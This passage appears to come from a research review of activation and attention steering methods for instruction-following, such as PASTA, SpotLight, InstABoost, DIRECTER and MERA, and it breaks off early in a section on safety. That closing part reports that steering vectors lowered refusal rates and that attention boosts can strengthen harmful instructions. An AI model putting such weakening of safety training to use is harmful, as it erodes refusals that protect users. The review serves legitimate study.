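SpotLight makes its largest corrections in heads that place almost no attention on the instruction, and makes no change to heads that already place at least 10% of their attention there. InstABoost, by contrast, barely changes heads with almost no attention on the instruction and shifts a lot of attention in heads that already attend to it. Guardieiro and colleagues use this to justify steering every head, arguing that a modest constant bias should do little harm in heads unrelated to the instruction.

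### Selected heads or all heads

Zhang and colleagues select heads because steering all of them made LLaMA-7B produce valid JSON less often than no steering did. To find useful heads, they steer each head alone on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, rank the heads for each task, and keep those near the top of every ranking. For LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads and four tasks, this takes about four million test runs, but it only has to be done once per model. When they took the best 400 heads for each task, 53 were on all four lists. Four random lists of that length would share about 24, so some heads do seem to be useful across tasks.

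The PASTA experiments used LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, two early models without instruction tuning. In one task, the model had to read a short biography and give the person's occupation in JSON. In another, it had to replace "she" and "he" with "they" in a biography. The table gives the percentage of successful answers. "Other tasks" means the heads were ranked without using the task being tested.

| Measure | Model | Prompt alone | Prompt with three examples | PASTA, heads from other tasks | PASTA, heads from all tasks |
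|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | LLaMA-7B | 60.0 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Correct occupation in JSON | LLaMA-7B | 54.9 | 73.6 | 49.1 | 85.1 |
| Valid JSON | GPT-J | 28.8 | 84.2 | 46.7 | 91.5 |
| Correct occupation in JSON | GPT-J | 25.1 | 72.7 | 34.7 | 18.6 |
| Pronouns changed | LLaMA-7B | 71.8 | 59.1 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Pronouns changed | GPT-J | 39.9 | 35.8 | 91.6 | 93.0 |

PASTA improved the format in every case, even with attention heads chosen on other tasks. Emphasizing the instruction in the text did not work as a substitute. When Zhang and colleagues put asterisks around the instruction, the share of LLaMA-7B's outputs that were valid JSON fell from 60.0% to 18.6%.

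PASTA can make answers less accurate, as the rows for the correct occupation show. With heads from all tasks, GPT-J wrote valid JSON 91.5% of the time but named the right occupation in only 18.6% of its answers, fewer than with the prompt alone. The occupation is in the biography, which lies outside the instruction span, so PASTA had reduced attention to the text that held the answer. With a reworded instruction, the same model reached 68.1%, so the loss is avoidable. But in LLaMA-7B, Zhang and colleagues found that steering more heads improved compliance up to a point and then began to reduce the quality of the answers. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

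SpotLight and InstABoost steer every head without this damage, probably because they usually push less hard. Silva and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They asked Mistral 7B to summarise English texts in French. Adding a bias of 2 in every head, which multiplies the instruction's attention weights by about 7, raised the share of French summaries from 29.4% to 60.4%. Using capital letters or the word "Important" made no notable difference. In Gemma 2 2B, a bias of 2 raised the share of French summaries from 43.4% to 59.8%, but a bias of 5 reduced it to 0.2%. A bias of 5 multiplies the weights by 148. If the instruction had 5% of the attention, this would raise it to 89%, slightly more than PASTA does in its selected heads.

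When the steering is mild, applying it to every attention head may work better than applying it to only a few. Venkateswaran and Contractor tried SpotLight on single heads and single layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy on IFEval often fell below that of the unsteered model. Steering one head in every layer helped, and steering all heads in all layers helped most. They conclude that information about the instructions is spread across the model.

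### SpotLight on one, ten and repeated instructions

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They first had another model, Mixtral 8x22B, rewrite the IFEval prompts so that the instructions came in a list after the task, which gave them a clear span to emphasise. They also used 1,000 prompts with ten instructions each. The table gives prompt-level loose accuracy in percent:

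| Model | IFEval, unsteered | IFEval, PASTA | IFEval, SpotLight | Ten instructions, unsteered | Ten instructions, PASTA | Ten instructions, SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42 | 42 | 53 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 32 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 50 | 54 | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 44 | 51 | 16 | 17 | 23 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 41 | 42 | 48 | 16 | 16 | 22 |
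| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 45 | 54 | 20 | 21 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49 | 52 | 55 | 21 | 22 | 28 |

SpotLight helped every model, and the two largest gained about as much as the small ones. On IFEval, average prompt-level accuracy rose from 43% to 51% and instruction-level accuracy from 55% to 62%, relative improvements of about 18% and 12%. Venkateswaran and Contractor give averages of 26% and 17%, but in their table only Qwen2.5 3B improved that much. The unsteered scores are also well below those other researchers report for some of the same models, so there may have been more room to improve than usual.

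On prompts with ten instructions, SpotLight raised instruction-level accuracy from 58% to 67% on average, but the models still followed all ten in less than 30% of their answers. PASTA gained only about one point on either set of prompts, far less than in the original tests. It may suit a single fixed task better than a list of instructions that changes with every prompt.

Steering does not seem to have made the answers worse. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, compared steered and unsteered answers from three models on these two sets and rated the steered answer higher in 49% to 58% of cases. Those ratings may partly reflect the better compliance, so they are weak evidence that the rest of the answer was as good as before.

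On ComplexBench, a benchmark that combines creative or reasoning tasks with several constraints, SpotLight most improved adherence to structural constraints such as templates and punctuation. It had a small effect on constraints about wording and none on requirements such as being helpful or supportive. A model may attend to "be supportive" and still write an unhelpful answer.

Attention steering should be particularly useful against instruction drift if drift results from diluted attention to the instruction. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight in five-turn conversations that stated five instructions at the start. It cut the average drop in accuracy from 18.2% to 9.3%, and the drop for Granite 3.1 8B from 22.1% to 6.3%.

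A user can also counter drift by repeating the instructions in every message. In a separate comparison, this cut the unsteered model's drop from about 20% to about 5%. SpotLight without repetition gave higher accuracy than repetition without SpotLight, and using both improved accuracy further. Repetition makes the prompt longer, but it needs no access to the model's internals, so any attention method for long conversations should have to outperform it.

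SpotLight also raised average exact-match accuracy from 50% to 55% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs hidden among eight distracting ones. Venkateswaran and Contractor emphasised the two supporting facts rather than an instruction, so the steered model was shown where to look while the unsteered model had to find the facts itself. The result is good evidence that attention steering can convey emphasis, but little evidence about instruction-following. A fairer baseline would have marked the same two facts in the prompt text.

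### InstABoost against written instructions and vectors

Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with the other attention methods, a written instruction alone and five ways of building or applying a steering vector. Their tasks included writing with one of six emotions, answering as if seeking power or wealth, answering factual questions correctly and completing toxic sentences politely. None of these is a format instruction of the kind IFEval checks. The table gives the success rate in percent for Llama 3 8B, averaged within each of these types of task:

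| Task type | No instruction | Written instruction | Best vector method | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions (6 tasks) | 4.3 | 69.3 | 52.7 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Power or wealth (4 tasks) | 16.0 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Factual questions (2 tasks) | 59.0 | 62.5 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxicity (1 task) | 5.0 | 64.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

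InstABoost clearly beat the written instruction on emotions. The largest gains were for fear (from 50% to 92%), sadness (60% to 94%) and joy (38% to 66%). It did somewhat better on power and wealth, the same on factual questions and slightly worse on toxicity, where the difference was well within the margin of error. Every method had little to reinforce on factual questions, because telling a model to answer correctly does not give it the knowledge it lacks.

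In a second model, Gemma 7B, InstABoost raised the average from 89% to 99% on emotions and from 46% to 60% on power and wealth. Two of the four power and wealth tasks did not improve.

In Llama 3, the best vector method did worse than the written instruction on each of the four types of task in the table, and which vector method was best varied by type. Difference-in-means vectors were the best on emotions but scored 1.5% on power and wealth. However, Guardieiro and colleagues appear to have used the vectors without the written instruction, while the attention methods always had it, so the vectors were replacing the instruction and the attention methods were reinforcing it. Heyman and Vandeputte found that vectors are much more effective as reinforcement, with S-PSR adding 7 to 24 points on format instructions. Those gains are at least as large as SpotLight's on IFEval, but the models, prompts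 and scoring differ too much to say which approach is better.

SpotLight's lead on emotions may also be misleading, because a classifier scored these answers only for the emotion they expressed. An answer could succeed while ignoring the question, so Guardieiro and colleagues had a language model rate relevance from 0 to 2. Asked to define art sadly, Llama 3 gave a relevant answer under SpotLight with a target of 20%. With a target of 40%, it wrote only about its own sadness and scored 0. With InstABoost at a multiplier of 19, it described art as a way to convey sorrow and loneliness and scored 2.

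Increasing the strength of the steering vectors made the text lose fluency and repeat itself, whereas attention steering mostly kept the text fluent but risked making it less relevant. Guardieiro and colleagues suggest that adding a vector can push the hidden state into regions the model never encountered in training. Changing the attention only re-weights information already in the prompt.

### Instruction and context as competing rules

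To explain both the gains and the loss of relevance, Guardieiro and colleagues model each step of writing as a competition between rules. Each rule has the form "if these facts hold, add this fact". Some rules come from the instruction, and the others from the user's question and the text so far. Attention determines how much weight each applicable rule gets.

Suppose that $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply. Boosting multiplies the weight of each instruction rule by $M$ before the softmax, which gives

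$$w_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{M}{mM + k}, \qquad w_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{mM + k}$$

With one instruction rule and 19 others, every rule starts with 5% of the attention. A multiplier of 10 raises the instruction rule to 10/29, or 34%, and lowers each of the others to 3.4%.

A competing rule that would override the instruction now has less weight, so it must be stronger to have the same effect. Guardieiro and colleagues prove that the strength it needs, either to erase an established fact or to force in an unsupported one, grows by at least the factor

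$$\frac{mM + k}{m + k}$$

In the example, this is 29/20, so a tenfold boost makes the instruction only 45% harder to override. With 199 competing rules instead of 19, it becomes only 4.5% harder. In this model, every new step adds at least one competing rule, so a constant boost protects the instruction less and less as the answer grows. This is a reason to increase the boost with the length of the text, as Xiang tried.

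The formula also shows how too large a bias can make the model miss the user's question. The question supplies competing rules that the model needs, such as "the topic is art". In the theory, a new fact is certain to register only if its total reaches 2/3, and a single rule from the question contributes $\mu/(mM + k)$, where the constant $\mu$ scales the updates. If $\mu = 15$ and we ignore a small error term, the rule about art contributes 15/20, or 0.75, without a boost, which is enough. With a multiplier of 10, it contributes 15/29, or 0.52, and the topic may not register. In this example, the guarantee holds up to a multiplier of 3.5.

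The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- All applicable rules have the same attention score before boosting, and all other rules score lower by at least a fixed gap.
- The bias is smaller than that gap, so it cannot bring in instruction rules that do not apply.
- Every instruction consists of simple if-then rules over facts that are either true or false.

Real attention scores vary from token to token, and "write sadly" is hard to express as a list of such rules. The theory explains the direction of the effects, but it cannot be used to calculate the right bias for a real model.

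Guardieiro and colleagues tested the attention bias on a small transformer trained to solve logic puzzles, using added text meant to make it break its rules. The larger the bias, the more often they had to repeat this text before the transformer forgot a fact or failed to apply a rule. On puzzles without the added text, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at a bias of 2.5, a multiplier of about 12. These results support the theory for the kind of system it describes, which is much simpler than a language model answering a question.

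They also use the theory to explain why SpotLight can make a model lose track of the question. Their theorem assumes that the instruction's share of attention reaches the target, but Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that a share raised by SpotLight never exceeds the target. With a target of 40%, the share ends up between 29% and 40%. A high target still leaves less attention for the question. The problem may also arise because SpotLight pushes every head close to the target, including heads that initially attended to the question and very little to the instruction. InstABoost leaves those heads nearly unchanged.

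### Strengthening the instruction without taking attention away

PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost all take attention away from the rest of the text. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the stored values instead of the attention weights. If the instruction has 5% of the attention, multiplying its values by 3.5 makes it contribute as much as if it had 17.5%, while the other tokens contribute as much as before.

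Zeng and colleagues tested this on conflicts, such as a system message that asks for English and a user message that asks for French. Their method, V-Steer, strengthens the system's instruction and weakens the user's, but only in attention heads where the user's instruction has more influence on the first word of the answer. Without steering, three models followed the system's instruction in 4% to 18% of cases. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" brought this to at most 32%, while V-Steer brought it to between 70% and 92%. They also re-weighted attention to the same two instructions in the style of PASTA and reached 58% to 79%, below V-Steer in every setting.

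These figures show that attention steering can resolve a direct conflict between instructions far more reliably than a more emphatic prompt. They are weaker evidence about ordinary instructions, which don't compete with another instruction. Editing only selected heads was still useful. When Zeng and colleagues edited the values in all heads instead, accuracy rose by about one point or less, but the share of answers that collapsed into repetition rose from 0.02% to 0.29%.

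### What attention steering needs

The main practical advantage of raising attention is that it doesn't require computing a vector for each new instruction. SpotLight and InstABoost work with any instruction the user can write, including those with arguments that vectors handle badly, such as an exact closing sentence. Both methods still require setting a strength. Venkateswaran and Contractor used one target for every task, while Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the multiplier. In Silva and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, the best bias was about 1 for retrieving a fact, 2 for French and 3 for JSON. PASTA is less practical because its search for heads takes about as much preparation as a trained method, as Kang and Kim point out.

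Raising attention to an instruction requires that the instruction be in the prompt and that the software know which tokens state it. Those tokens are easy to identify when a company's system prompt never changes, but harder when a user writes "In two sentences and without commas, tell me about Messi", because the instructions and the task share a sentence. Venkateswaran and Contractor list such mixed prompts as a limitation, and their rewriting step needs a second model.

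V-Steer often works well enough with approximate spans. When Zeng and colleagues had language models pick out the conflicting instructions, with one worked example in the prompt, V-Steer did almost as well as with exact spans. Treating the entire system message and the entire user message as the two spans also worked in most settings, but in one, accuracy fell from 79% to 49%. Because the user message also contains the task, weakening all of it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 2.3 points on IFEval and 8.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

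Attention steering also requires access to the attention computation, so it cannot be used on models available only through a company's interface. It tends to slow generation too, because the fastest attention software never stores the attention weights that these methods adjust.

Another objection, from *The Safety Operator* (2026), is that boosting can't weaken an instruction below its normal level, even when a rule is causing unwanted refusals. This is true of SpotLight and InstABoost as published, but other forms of attention steering can use a negative bias to reduce attention to a span. Zeng and colleagues did this in their comparison to weaken the user's conflicting instruction.

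## What happens when steering is too strong, and can it be prevented?

Steering a model too strongly can make it repeat itself, write nonsense or ignore the user's question. The safeguard with the best evidence for instruction-following is DIRECTER, a method that rejects a steered word if the unsteered model gives it too low a probability. It raised accuracy on IFEval by 0.3 to 4.3 points in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. People and a language model also rated the text from only one of these models, and DIRECTER did no visible harm to it.

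### Repetition, nonsense and factual errors

Stolfo and colleagues print three of the answers from Phi-3 Mini whose quality fell most under vector steering:

- They asked for a story in list form about a film villain named Wan Wan and steered towards capital letters. The list got stuck: items 14 and 16 were identical, and item 17 began to repeat item 15.
- They asked how the 13 colonies differed from Britain's other colonies in North America. The steered model listed ten of the 13 correctly, then added Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi, with a note beside each that it was not originally a British colony.
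- A limerick about writing a limerick lost its rhyme scheme.

Stolfo and colleagues measured quality with yes/no questions. GPT-4o wrote five for each base query, such as whether an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency gives its political and economic context. GPT-4o then answered the questions for each response, and the quality score is the share of "yes" answers. GPT-4o did not see the instruction, so the score reflects only how well the response answers the base query. The score fell from 1 to 0.4 for the repetitive list, from 0.8 to 0 for the answer about the colonies, and from 0.8 to 0.2 for the limerick. A low score does not always mean oversteering, since they attribute the limerick's drop to small, arbitrary differences in the output.

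On average, steering towards a format reduced the quality of answers only a little. Quality fell slightly in three of the four models when the prompt contained the instruction. It fell somewhat more when the prompt left the instruction out, but by about as much as when the instruction was written into the prompt without steering. Some loss is normal, since an answer that must satisfy a constraint often covers less.

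But a small average loss can hide a few ruined answers. For required words, the average loss was at most about 0.03. Most scores moved by less than 0.25 in either direction, but a few moved by more than 0.4. If five of 86 answers each lost 0.5 and the rest stayed the same, the average loss would be about 0.03.

Stolfo and colleagues varied the steering strength for forbidden words and plotted accuracy against quality. Stronger steering made Phi-3 avoid the word more often but lowered its quality score, whether or not the prompt also stated the ban. Both changes were gradual, so a user can choose a compromise, but no strength improved accuracy without reducing quality.

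Compliance checks are poor at catching oversteering. The stuck list about Wan Wan was in capitals, as intended, so it would pass a check for capitals. IFEval's check for sections accepts empty sections, so a search for the best layer can favour a layer that produces them. Stolfo and colleagues saw more oversteering failures in Phi-3 and Mistral than in the Gemma models, and suggest that Gemma's longer training made it more robust.

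In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered Mistral 7B towards Italian and asked it in English to name two types of desert. At a steering strength of 1, it answered in good Italian. At a strength of 4, it still used only Italian words, but they made no sense.

Difference-in-means vectors fail in a similar way when the target is an emotion. Guardieiro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B "How do you define art?" and steered it towards sadness. At a strength of 0.4, the model wrote that art reflects pain and struggle. At 0.6, it fell into a loop about "a sense of loss that is a sense of grief", and the response scored 0 out of 2 for both fluency and relevance.

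Models seldom recover from bad steering on their own. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered models away from the user's task and checked whether their answers returned to it while the steering was still active. This happened 3.8% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and less than 1% of the time in smaller models.

### Losing the question

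With SpotLight at a target of 40%, the model ignored the same question about art. Its fluency score was 1 out of 2, the same as at a target of 20%, so a fluency check would not have revealed the problem. With InstABoost, the model stayed on topic, but its fluency score fell from 2 to 1 when the multiplier rose from 3 to 19.

A target of 40% exceeds the 30% limit that Guardieiro and colleagues set in their main comparison. But they chose each method's strength by its success rate and required a minimum level of fluency, not of relevance, so they could select a setting that makes the model neglect the question.

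Attention steering can also degrade the text and even reduce compliance. Kang and Kim ran PASTA and SpotLight on Llama 3.1 8B at strengths taken from the original papers, and they give SpotLight's recommended target as 30%. When one prompt asked the model to repeat the request word for word before answering it, the model under PASTA instead copied out the instruction: "First repeat the sentence above word for word without change." When another prompt asked for company names in capitals, the model under SpotLight began in capitals, then switched to lowercase and repeatedly suggested "Fare Tracker".

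On IFEval as a whole, the unsteered model followed every instruction in 73.5% of prompts, compared with 66.7% under PASTA and 59.7% under SpotLight. With weaker settings, including a 10% target for SpotLight, both methods beat the unsteered model, scoring about 76%.

### How DIRECTER checks each token

Kang and Kim presented DIRECTER, short for "dynamic rejection steering", at ICLR 2026. It starts with very strong attention steering and weakens it whenever the result looks implausible. For each new token, it works as follows:

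1. Run the model without steering to get its probabilities for the next token.
2. Multiply the instruction's stored keys by 100 in every layer and run the model again.
3. Find the token that is now the most likely. Accept it if its unsteered probability is at least $\beta$ times that of the unsteered model's top token.
4. Otherwise, halve the number of steered layers and try again. In a model with 32 layers, the attempts use 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If all six fail, use the unsteered prediction.

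If $p$ gives the unsteered probabilities, $t^*$ is the unsteered top token and $\tilde{t}$ the steered one, the test in step 3 is

$$p(\tilde{t}) \ge \beta\, p(t^*)$$

Kang and Kim set $\beta$ to 0.5. Suppose the instruction forbids commas, and the unsteered model gives a comma a probability of 0.6, the word "and" 0.32 and the word "comma" 0.01. The threshold is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If steering makes "and" the most likely token, DIRECTER accepts it, because 0.32 is above the threshold. If steering makes the model start repeating the instruction, so that "comma" becomes the most likely token, DIRECTER rejects it, because 0.01 is below the threshold, and tries again with 16 layers.

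A skip rule avoids much of the extra computation. If "and" had a probability of only 0.25, no alternative to the comma could pass, so DIRECTER would not try steering. With $\beta = 0.5$, steering is always skipped when the top token's probability is above 2/3, because the other tokens then share less than 1/3. Skipping does not change the answer if the model always picks the most likely token, as it did in these experiments.

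The test therefore limits steering to close decisions. DIRECTER can change a choice between a comma and "and", but it cannot correct a mistake if the unsteered model is confident in it. The test also checks one token at a time, given the text so far, so once a model has begun to repeat itself, more repetition may be plausible under the unsteered model too.

Kang and Kim weaken the steering by applying it to fewer layers, because results were stable for scaling factors from 10 to 100,000. The attention formula suggests why. Scaling a key by 100 also scales its attention score by 100, so the softmax already gives nearly all the weight to the instruction token with the highest positive score, and a larger factor changes little.

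To decide which layers to keep, DIRECTER ranks them once, after it has processed the prompt. It steers each layer $\ell$ alone and measures how much this disturbs the attention parts of all the layers:

$$\text{sensitivity}(\ell) \propto \sum_{j}\left[d\big(\mathbf{a}_j,\ \mathbf{b}_j^{(\ell)}\big) + d\big(\mathbf{a}_j^{(\ell)},\ \mathbf{b}_j\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_j$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$ are the input and output of attention in layer $j$, the superscript $(\ell)$ marks their values when layer $\ell$ is steered, and $d$ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). The first term measures changes to a layer's output, and the second measures changes that reach a layer through its input. Each halving drops the least sensitive layers, because dropping the most sensitive first would leave layers that are often too weak to change any token.

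### Results on instructions, long documents and arithmetic

Kang and Kim compared DIRECTER with other attention methods and with prompts that put asterisks around the instruction, put quotation marks around it, or included worked examples. They used three tests, the first of which was IFEval, where they averaged the strict and loose scores. The second, LIFBench, tests instructions about long lists and documents. They kept 467 of its 2,766 items, leaving out the longest because of memory limits. In the third, which they built themselves, the model has to solve a school arithmetic problem and give the solution in JSON, and the format and the answer are scored separately.

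The results for Llama 3.1 8B are percentages. The LIFBench column averages three scores, and the last column averages all seven scores from the three tests.

| Method | IFEval, prompt-level | LIFBench | Arithmetic, valid format | Arithmetic, correct answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 73.5 | 57.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 70.0 |
| Asterisks | 75.3 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 71.4 |
| Quotation marks | 72.7 | 58.1 | 77.5 | 84.0 | 69.9 |
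| Worked examples | 74.8 | 51.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 71.2 |
| PASTA, first setting | 66.7 | 48.8 | 99.2 | 48.1 | 62.3 |
| PASTA, tuned | 76.5 | 58.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 | 71.0 |
| SpotLight, first setting | 59.7 | 49.4 | 98.8 | 38.0 | 59.4 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 76.3 | 57.0 | 95.4 | 78.7 | 72.1 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 62.0 | 99.1 | 86.9 | 76.5 |

On IFEval, the gain of 5.3 points means that the model followed every instruction in about 29 more of the 541 prompts.

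The arithmetic test shows the harm from oversteering most clearly. Tuned PASTA produced valid JSON almost every time, but the share of correct answers fell from 82.7% to 62.7%. As in its original test on biographies, PASTA had reduced attention to the text the model needed for its answer. PASTA might have lost less accuracy with better preparation, since Kang and Kim tuned both rival methods on IFEval only and chose PASTA's heads with 10 or 11 examples per benchmark, while the original work used up to 1,000 per task.

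DIRECTER got the format right just as often and raised the share of correct answers to 86.9%. But worked examples in the prompt did equally well, and they don't require access to the model's internals. The format score accounts for 2.8 points of DIRECTER's average gain of 6.5. Its advantage over worked examples comes mainly from the long documents, where the examples made the model worse.

The gains were smaller in other models. The next table gives accuracy on IFEval, averaged over prompts and individual instructions. "Best prompting" is the highest-scoring of the three kinds of prompting for each model, so the comparison slightly favors prompting.

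| Model | Unsteered | Best prompting | PASTA, tuned | SpotLight, tuned | DIRECTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.3 | 61.4 | 59.7 | 60.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.9 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 62.8 | 67.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.4 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.6 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 83.5 |

DIRECTER was the only steering method that never did worse than no steering. But it made almost no difference in the 1B model, worked examples beat it in the 3B model, and SpotLight beat it in the 7B model. The largest gain was in Llama 3.1 8B, which Kang and Kim used for most of their other experiments.

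GPT-4o mini judged whether answers to IFEval prompts completed the underlying task, ignoring format. The unsteered Llama 3.1 8B did so in 84.8% of its answers, compared with 91.7% for DIRECTER and 81.1% for tuned PASTA. Ten people then rated answers to 50 of the prompts without knowing which method had produced them, and their figures were 84.0%, 85.9% and 81.5% respectively. They gave the writing an average of 4.36 out of 5 for both the unsteered model and DIRECTER, and 4.17 for PASTA. The human ratings support the claim that DIRECTER doesn't make answers worse, but the improvement they found in task completion is only about one answer in 50.

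### Where DIRECTER's gain comes from

Kang and Kim removed or changed parts of the method one at a time, again on IFEval with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 77.5 |
| Random tokens of the prompt instead of the instruction | 79.2 ± 1.1 |
| Layer ranking reversed | 79.0 |
| Layers in random order | 80.2 ± 0.7 |
| Full method | 81.8 |

The plausibility test matters more than the ranking. With the layers in random order, the method kept 2.7 of its 4.3 points. Without the test, steering one or two layers throughout the answer helped slightly, and steering more layers caused a steep decline. The exact threshold mattered less, since values of $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.7 all beat the unsteered version of every model on every test.

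Kang and Kim take the result for random tokens as reassurance that steering the wrong words does little harm, but it also suggests that perhaps as much as 1.7 points of the 4.3-point gain does not come from emphasising the instruction. Some of the random tokens must have belonged to the instruction, and the 1.7-point figure is uncertain by about a point, so the true share could be much smaller. Emphasising any part of the prompt might also help by countering the dilution of attention as the answer grows. Random tokens are a stricter baseline than no steering, and DIRECTER's lead over them is 2.6 points.

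DIRECTER still depends on correctly identifying the instruction in the prompt. The main tests used rewritten prompts that list the instructions separately. When Llama 3.1 8B had to find the instruction in the original prompts itself, DIRECTER raised prompt-level accuracy by 2.2 points instead of 5.3. For example, when a prompt requested a letter "in all lowercase letters", the model picked "ask them to go and vote" as the instruction.

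The plausibility test also works with other methods. Kang and Kim added it to PASTA and SpotLight at the strengths that had caused the worst damage, and weakened the steering in steps whenever a token failed the test. Both methods recovered much of their lost accuracy, although DIRECTER remained better. With the test, the model copied the required sentence under PASTA and kept its output in capitals under SpotLight.

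### Varying the strength during an answer

Scalena and colleagues adjust the strength of a steering vector at every token. They first compared simpler schedules on Mistral 7B, with vectors for languages, formality and safety. Steering only the first token usually failed. For a question about deserts, the Italian vector first produced the Italian word "Due" ("two"), but the model continued as if the word were English, with "Due to the arid climate". Steering every token equally kept the answer in Italian but led to nonsense at high strengths. Steadily reducing the strength to zero worked better, but the best starting value depended on the property being steered.

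Their own method, Dynamic Activation Composition, sets the strength by how much steering would change the next prediction. It compares the unsteered probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $\tilde{p}$ at a strength of 2, keeping only the likeliest tokens, and computes

$$\alpha = \min\left(\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{\tilde{p}(t)},\ 2\right)$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose that at the start of an answer the unsteered model gives an English word a probability of 0.9 and an Italian word 0.1, and that steering reverses these. The strength is then about 1.76. A few words later, the text is in Italian, so the unsteered model gives the English word only 0.1. Steering lowers that to 0.05, and the strength drops to about 0.02.

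In their experiments, too, the steering strength generally fell sharply after the first few tokens. When they steered for a language and a second property together, the method usually gave the best balance between control and fluency. They tested only one model and none of IFEval's format instructions. The method might work less well for a ban on commas, since commas remain likely throughout the answer.

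When steering would change the prediction a great deal, Scalena and colleagues' Dynamic Activation Composition steers harder, while Kang and Kim's DIRECTER steers less. Both choices make sense in their own setting. Scalena and colleagues leave the instruction out of the prompt, so the unsteered model has no information that the user wants, say, Italian, and a large change in the prediction means that steering is needed. In Kang and Kim's tests, the prompt includes the instruction, so when the unsteered model gives a word a low probability, that is a useful warning.

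### Steering only when it should help

Another way to limit the damage is to steer only some prompts or tokens. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced one such method, CAST, which is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and answer the rest normally. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), CAST compares the model's activations with a "condition vector" while the model processes the prompt, and adds a refusal vector if the cosine similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold.

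Such a gate fails when its detector misclassifies a prompt. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests, which cut accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks to 0% in every model tested. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that CAST often failed to trigger in Gemma 2 2B, so it did little to reduce toxic text, however strong the vector. Both papers propose rival methods and may not have found CAST's best settings. But even with better settings, CAST would decide whether to steer only once, from the prompt, so it could not respond when an answer starts to go wrong.

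Steering only on selected inputs, known as gating, can still improve the trade-off between benefit and harm. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models towards saying that they did not know an answer, either on every question or only where a probe detected doubt. When both methods did equal harm on a comparison group of questions, the probe-gated method increased abstention on uncertain errors more: by 29 points against 25 in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma.

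Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, add a statistical test of whether steering helps at all. Their method, MERA, trains a linear probe $\mathbf{w}$ to predict the model's error from its activation $\mathbf{h}$. It steers only if the predicted error exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and then only as far as the threshold:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\max(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} - \theta)}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

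With a threshold of 0.4, MERA lowers a predicted error of 0.7 to exactly 0.4 and does not steer when the predicted error is 0.3. The coefficient rule of Stolfo and colleagues also moves activations to a target, but it pulls back activations that have already passed the target.

To choose the threshold, Hedström and colleagues try $K$ values on $N$ separate examples. They keep a value only if it raises accuracy by more than

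$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a false positive. If no value passes, they do not steer. Stolfo and colleagues also leave the model alone when no layer helps in validation, but they make no allowance for chance.

The test prevented many drops in accuracy. Hedström and colleagues ran 60 comparisons, covering six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, five classification and multiple-choice tasks, and two ways of reading the answer. An ordinary difference-in-means vector lowered accuracy in 25 of the 60. Under MERA's rules, the same kind of vector lowered accuracy in none, raised it in 15, and left it unchanged in 45. When MERA used its own error probe instead, it raised accuracy in 24 comparisons and lowered it slightly in two.

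Hedström and colleagues did not test the rule on instruction-following, where it might reject useful steering. With their settings of $K = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and the about 450 examples that Stolfo and colleagues had for each format instruction, steering would have to raise accuracy by more than 9 points to pass. With the eight validation prompts that Stolfo and colleagues actually used, the required gain would be 69 points.

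## Does steering for instruction-following weaken safety training?

Steering can weaken a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, even when its writing stays fluent. In three small models, a vector for JSON output and a vector for general compliance each lowered the refusal rate. Attention steering can have the opposite effect when the instruction is itself a safety rule, but it strengthens harmful instructions just as easily.

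### A JSON vector and a compliance vector

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied the case where developers steer a model only to make it more useful. It tested two steering vectors on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B.

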